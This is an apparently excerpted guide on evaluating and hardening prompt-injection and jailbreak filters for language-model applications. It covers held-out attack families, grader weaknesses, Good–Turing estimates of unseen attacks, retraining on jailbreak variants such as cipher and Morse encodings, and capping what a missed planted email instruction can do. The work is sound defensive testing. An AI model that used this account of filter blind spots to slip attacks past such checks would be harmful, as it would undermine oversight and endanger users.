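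Some graders are that weak. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language model that checked the work of agents handling transactions. The model detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure, and it flagged no failures in the paper's main batch. The paper concludes that a failure rate of zero from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the results.

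A run can also show no successful attacks because the attacker model declined to attack or the application returned empty replies. One check is to send the same attacks to the application with its protections switched off. If hardly any succeed there either, the original result is not evidence that the protections work.

If the team repairs the filter after each run, a clean first run is better evidence than a clean fifth run, because by then the tool's attacks are part of the development set. A confirmed miss is easier to interpret than a clean run, because one real attack that gets past the filter proves the filter has a weakness, however few ideas the tool tried.

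## How can a team measure the gap and narrow it?

To measure the generalisation gap, a team needs to test its filter on attacks that played no part in building it, and to count the results by attack idea as well as by message. Narrowing the gap takes a steady supply of such attacks, because an attack is no longer a fair test once the developers have studied it to repair the filter.

### Splitting the attacks

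If a team combines attacks from its own developers, garak, promptfoo and some public datasets, then shuffles all the messages and holds out a fifth, reworded copies of the same attack end up in both the held-out set and the remaining messages.

The team should instead keep related attacks together when it splits the data. It should split by attack family, because a repair aimed at one attack often catches others built on the same idea. It should also split by author, because people reuse phrases, and by source, because each collection has its own format. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test is a split by source.

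Groups based on family, author and source overlap. One developer may have written attacks in six families, and one family may appear in four collections. If the team kept together all attacks that share any of the three, it might end up with a single group. It can instead run separate tests, holding out some families in one, an author in another and a source in a third. Each test needs a filter built without the held-out attacks. The team can easily train a classifier without them, but developers who write rules by hand can't forget attacks they've read, so testing their rules requires attacks they haven't seen.

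Near-duplicates are a further problem, because people copy attacks from one collection to another. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, a vendor's evaluation of its own filter, describe one way to find them. Software cuts each text into overlapping pieces of five characters. If A and B are the sets of pieces from two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of pieces they share, divided by the number of distinct pieces in both together. Texts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more go into one group, as do texts linked by a chain of near-duplicates. The whole group stays on one side of the split.

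A message of 100 characters has 96 overlapping five-character pieces. Replacing one five-letter word in the middle changes 9 of them, so the two versions share 87 of 105 different pieces, a similarity of 0.83. Replacing two such words that are well apart lowers the similarity to 0.68, and the software no longer links the messages. The method therefore finds little besides copies among short attacks. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrasing, translation and encoding defeat it, and plan to add comparisons by meaning. A person still has to sort the attacks into families.

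### Freezing the filter and the threshold

Before scoring the held-out attacks, the team should freeze everything that affects the filter's decisions, including the patterns, the stored examples, the model version, the instructions to a judge and the threshold. It should choose the threshold on development data and use that threshold for every test set, since the deployed filter will have only one.

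Goehausen and Sousa tested their filter, Gate, on 12,111 texts from 16 public datasets. They used one threshold for all the datasets, chosen for the best F1 with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. For comparisons with competitors, they also chose separate thresholds for individual datasets. On 125 texts from BIPIA, F1 was 80.2% at the common threshold and 91.9% at a threshold chosen on those same texts. Goehausen and Sousa warn that choosing a threshold on the test texts overstates the score. Some of the difference may also arise because the common threshold suits BIPIA badly, but a deployed filter would have the same problem.

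They give conflicting accounts of how they chose the common threshold. In one passage they describe a search over the same predictions that they report, and in another they say they used separate data. Tuning one number on 12,000 texts can't inflate F1 by much. But if they did use the same predictions, they set the reported false-positive rate of 1.0% as a target, so it isn't an estimate of the rate on new traffic.

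### Reading a vendor's own results

At the common threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of the attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%. But about 73% of the texts were attacks, so a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 84%. Gate's catch rate was 92.7% when every dataset was weighted equally. Its F1 was only 74.6% on ilion-bench, a dataset with an unusual role-playing structure.

The main results also come from a split by row. Goehausen and Sousa checked them with a second test that kept near-duplicates together, but they don't state how far F1 fell, so a reader can't tell how much of the 97.4% depends on near-duplicates.

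Other limits come from the vendor's choices. Goehausen and Sousa used only public datasets for which a competitor had published a result, and they took competitors' scores from other papers instead of rerunning the filters. Customers use a version of Gate with further training on private data, so its scores may differ. They disclose all this, and also say the public attacks have almost certainly appeared in the training data of the models underlying Gate and its competitors. Parts of their procedure are worth copying, but someone else needs to confirm the scores.

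### Reporting results by family

The invented example from earlier shows why a team should report each family separately. The filter caught 62% of 400 outside attacks, which came from 20 families of 20 attacks each. Suppose it caught 19 attacks in each of the eight families the team already knew, and 20, 19, 17, 14, 10, 7, 5, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0 in the twelve new ones. Almost none of the families has a catch rate close to the 62% average, so the team needs the separate counts to see which families' attacks get through nearly every time.

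The report should give the false-positive rate at the same threshold, measured on harmless messages that the team has also held out by source. Shire and Kim found that a filter can overfit to harmless messages too.

The margin of error should also reflect the number of families. If the 400 attacks were independent, the 95% interval around 62% would run from 57% to 67%. But the results vary much more between families than within them. When the families are the same size, the team can treat each family's catch rate as one observation. If s is the standard deviation of those rates and F is the number of families, the standard error is

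SE = s / √F

Here s is about 40 percentage points and F is 20, so the standard error is 9 points. The 95% interval runs from 43% to 81%, almost four times as wide as before. Doubling the number of families would reduce the margin of error from 19 points to about 13. Even the wider interval assumes that the 20 families are a random sample of those that attackers use.

Goehausen and Sousa calculated their intervals by redrawing their test set at random 10,000 times and measuring how much the score varied. They drew individual texts, which makes the intervals too narrow if many texts share an idea. A team can use the same method but draw whole families of related texts.

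### A regression suite and a discovery set

A team needs two collections of attacks. The regression suite holds attacks the filter once missed or the developers have used to repair it. The filter should catch all of them, and a failure means a recent change has broken something. The discovery set holds attacks the developers haven't read. The team uses it to estimate how well the filter handles other people's attacks, so a score below 100% is normal.

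Strands Agents' *Red teaming* advises developers to rerun the same attacks after a repair and keep the successful ones as a regression suite. It warns that passing in one category of risk doesn't show how a system will do in the others. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also considers fixed suites useful for comparing systems, but expects a red-teaming tool to find new failures too. It scores a tool partly on how much its attacks differ from known families and public examples.

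Someone who doesn't repair the filter should keep the discovery set and give the developers only the overall catch rate and false-positive rate. The developers would know what to fix even from a list of the attack families that got through. When they need details, they can open part of the set, but every attack they read then moves to the regression suite.

### One round of repairs

In the continuing example, the team starts with a regression suite of 40 attacks and a discovery set of 400. It divides the discovery set at random by family and opens ten families, which contain 200 attacks. Four of these families were already in the regression suite and six are new. The filter misses 76 of the 200 attacks. The developers repair the filter until it catches all 200, then add them to the regression suite. A colleague runs the 200 unopened attacks before and after the repairs.

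| | Before repairs | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 40 of 40 (100%) | 240 of 240 (100%) |
| Unopened attacks, families in the original suite | 76 of 80 (95%) | 77 of 80 (96%) |
| Unopened attacks, other families | 48 of 120 (40%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| All unopened attacks | 124 of 200 (62%) | 137 of 200 (68.5%) |
| Harmless messages flagged | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%) |

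The gap has narrowed from 38 points to 31.5. Some of the repairs were broad enough to catch attacks in families the developers hadn't seen, but they also caused a few more false alarms. The colleague should check whether the 13 extra catches come from several families or just one, since a gain in one family could easily be luck.

If the team had split the discovery set by row, opening ten attacks from each of the 20 families, the developers would have worked on every family. This filter catches about 95% of new attacks in families its developers have worked on, so it would have scored about the same on the unopened half, and the team would have concluded that the gap was almost gone.

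The team can reuse the unopened half, but it also needs new attack families to replace those it opened. These can come from a later version of garak, a different attacker model in promptfoo, a colleague in another department, or attacks that people have tried on the live application.

### How likely is the next attack to be new?

A discovery set can also show how much a source of attacks still has to offer. Suppose an attacker model with fixed instructions writes 200 attacks independently. The team sorts them into 23 families, and 9 of those families contain only one attack. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next attack will belong to a new family as

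f₁ / n = 9 / 200 = 4.5%

where f₁ is the number of families that appear exactly once and n is the number of attacks. To see why this works, remove one of the 200 attacks at random. It belongs to a family that the other 199 lack only if it is the sole member of its family, and the chance of picking such an attack is 9 in 200.

At 4.5%, the team can expect a new family about once in every 22 attacks. The team can't tell from this rate how many families remain, because it could come from one fairly common family or a hundred rare ones. The estimate is also rough. Its mean squared error is known to be below 1/n, which for 200 attacks only guarantees a typical error below about 7 percentage points.

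The team may care more about new kinds of miss, meaning attacks that get through from families with no earlier misses. To estimate the chance that the next attack will be one, it can keep the filter unchanged, count the families in which exactly one of the 200 attacks got through, and divide by 200. If there are 6 such families, the chance is about 3%.

The estimate depends on how the team divides attacks into families. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the rule to text from language models, notes that grouping texts by wording leaves some paraphrases in separate groups. This creates more single-member groups and raises the estimate.

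The rule also applies only to the generator that wrote the attacks. If the attacker model never writes in Welsh, the missing 4.5% doesn't include attacks in Welsh. A fixed list of garak prompts isn't a random sample of anything larger, so the rule can't show what the list leaves out.

### What software testers learned from the rule

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the rule while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses that history to introduce a problem in software testing. A fuzzer sends huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to try to make it fail. If it finds no failures in a week, the tester has to decide whether to continue.

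In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) compared the tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still missing. For the tester, a species might be one path through the program's code. The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next input will follow a new path. Böhme argued that if the fuzzer has found no errors so far, this chance is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals one. He stressed that the result holds only for inputs the fuzzer can generate.

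The rule assumes that the fuzzer keeps sampling in the same way, but many fuzzers concentrate on inputs similar to those that recently reached new code. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and still found the estimates reasonably accurate. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the standard estimates were substantially too low for this kind of fuzzer. A tester who relied on them might stop too early, when reaching the desired level of risk would take a run orders of magnitude longer.

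Feedback-driven attacks on a filter raise the same problem, and the attacker can also become repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports on three runs of an adaptive attack generator. By round 12, attacks with the same goal had become 37% to 39% less varied in meaning, although they succeeded more often than at the start. The drop was smaller after correcting for length, and the experiment's stopping point depended on the data, so the exact figures are uncertain. If a generator's attacks become less varied like this, fewer families will appear only once in later rounds, and the Good–Turing estimate will fall even if the filter hasn't improved. The team should therefore apply the rule only to attacks written without feedback.

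The rule can also overestimate risk. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that this happened when one input could reach several pieces of code that usually run together, because the rule counted each piece as a separate discovery. In the paper's tests, a tester who relied on the rule would have spent seven times as long as necessary. Attacks can overlap in a similar way, for example when a role-play prompt is also encoded, so the team should assign each attack to a single family or count each combination as its own family.

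*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the rule to cases that appear in a sample, but too rarely to give reliable results. A filter team could use this to estimate how many attacks will come from families it has seen fewer than five examples of.

### Stopping when the number looks good

A team that recalculates the estimate after every batch will be tempted to stop when the estimate happens to be low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound that remains valid however often the team checks it. The calculation resembles a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below some level. Each test that reveals nothing new increases the winnings, and each new kind of failure reduces them. Once the winnings are large enough, the team can accept that the chance is below that level.

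The bound was tested on about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, in which a language model had found 538 kinds of failure. In 97.3% of 1,000 simulated test campaigns, the bound stayed above the true chance of a new failure throughout, against a target of at least 95%. It was also tighter than bounds calculated from the Good–Turing rule. But certifying that the chance was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average, far more than most small teams would test. When a language model labelled the failures and people checked only some of them, human labels fell to 896, but sessions rose to 8,943.

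In this method, a developer can define "new" as any failure that the existing repairs wouldn't prevent. This definition suits a filter team better than counting families because it directly measures how broad the repairs are. It requires that later repairs never undo earlier ones, which the regression suite checks.

### Retraining on a few new attacks

The best-documented way to narrow the gap is to generate many variants of each new attack and train the filter on them. Peng, Michael and colleagues tested this on six published kinds of jailbreak in *Rapid Response* (2024). For each kind, they gave a language model as little as one successful example and had it write 1,000 attempts in the same style with other harmful goals. They then used these attempts to adapt Llama Guard 2, an input filter placed in front of three models.

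Retraining the filter on one example of each kind of attack cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold. For modified versions that the filter hadn't trained on, the reduction was more than 15-fold. One of these tests used Morse code after the filter had trained on requests written in a Caesar cipher or as numeric character codes. Peng and colleagues adjusted the threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so the improvement didn't come from a stricter setting. However, their harmless training and test messages came from the same collection, which probably made false alarms look rarer than they would be elsewhere.

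They also had a language model write regular expressions to block the attacks. On attacks of the same kinds, these did almost as well as retraining the filter, but they did considerably worse on the modified versions. This supports the earlier argument that a narrow fix and a broad one can perform similarly on familiar attacks. For the retrained filter, generating more variants helped much more than using a better model to write them.

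In the invented example's terms, Peng and colleagues improved the catch rate for known families and families close to them. They had an example from each of the six families before the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would catch a seventh. The method still shortens the time during which a new family works, if someone notices the first attack.

Some later systems try to detect the gap automatically. Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard, their self-updating filter, on a series of new jailbreaks. It needed between 2 and 38 updates to reach its best catch rate on each, with a median of 2, compared with a median of 4 for LlamaGuard. Retraining can make a filter perform worse on familiar material, but AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on such material was still 85% after the last update.

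*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter that has been updated six times in live use. Software monitors the traffic for new forms of jailbreak and for harmful topics that the filter doesn't cover, and a confirmed case triggers a round of retraining. The current filter helps select the new training examples, so it may discard the ones it is worst at classifying.

*DARWIN* (2026) continuously trains a filter against an attacker that develops new strategies, and reports an average catch rate of 95.0% on nine benchmarks. The attacker could still have blind spots that the benchmarks share, so a discovery set from a different source would be a better test.

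### More varied data and combinations of filters

In Fomin's study, training on other collections of the same kind of attack helped a lot with plain harmful requests but hardly at all with indirect injections. A team should therefore use held-out attacks to check whether each new collection helps, instead of assuming that more data is better.

A team can also combine filters that make different mistakes. Goehausen and Sousa used several classifiers in Gate and measured the agreement between their decisions using Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pairs of classifiers scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Goehausen and Sousa claim that the combination has none of the individual classifiers' blind spots, but this can't be true of an attack that every classifier misses.

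How much a second filter adds depends on how often it misses the same attacks as the first. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks, and the application blocks any message that either one flags, only 4% of attacks would get past both if their mistakes were independent. If the filters' agreement on those attacks had a kappa of 0.5, 12% would. That is still a large improvement on 20%, but a second filter can also add false alarms. If each filter flags 1% of harmless messages, together they could flag as many as 2%.

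Running several filters on every message also takes time. In Gate, about 90% of requests need only the first stage, and the rest go to a slower second stage. Half of all requests finish within 53 milliseconds, but the second stage raises the average to 104 milliseconds.

### Limiting what a missed attack can do

None of these methods brings the miss rate to zero, and even a low miss rate can allow serious harm. Li and colleagues point out that testing on samples can't bound the expected harm from unseen failures if a failure too rare to appear in the sample could do unlimited harm. The application itself therefore has to limit how much harm a missed attack can do.

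Goehausen and Sousa describe an assistant that can read a user's inbox and send email. If the filter misses one planted sentence, the attacker may be able to send messages in the user's name or forward private ones. If the assistant can only write drafts that the user must approve, the same missed sentence can do much less harm. A shop can also program its refund system to reject any refund above £50, whatever the language model outputs. An attacker who gets past the filter then gains at most £50 per refund, and a cap on the number of refunds limits the total.
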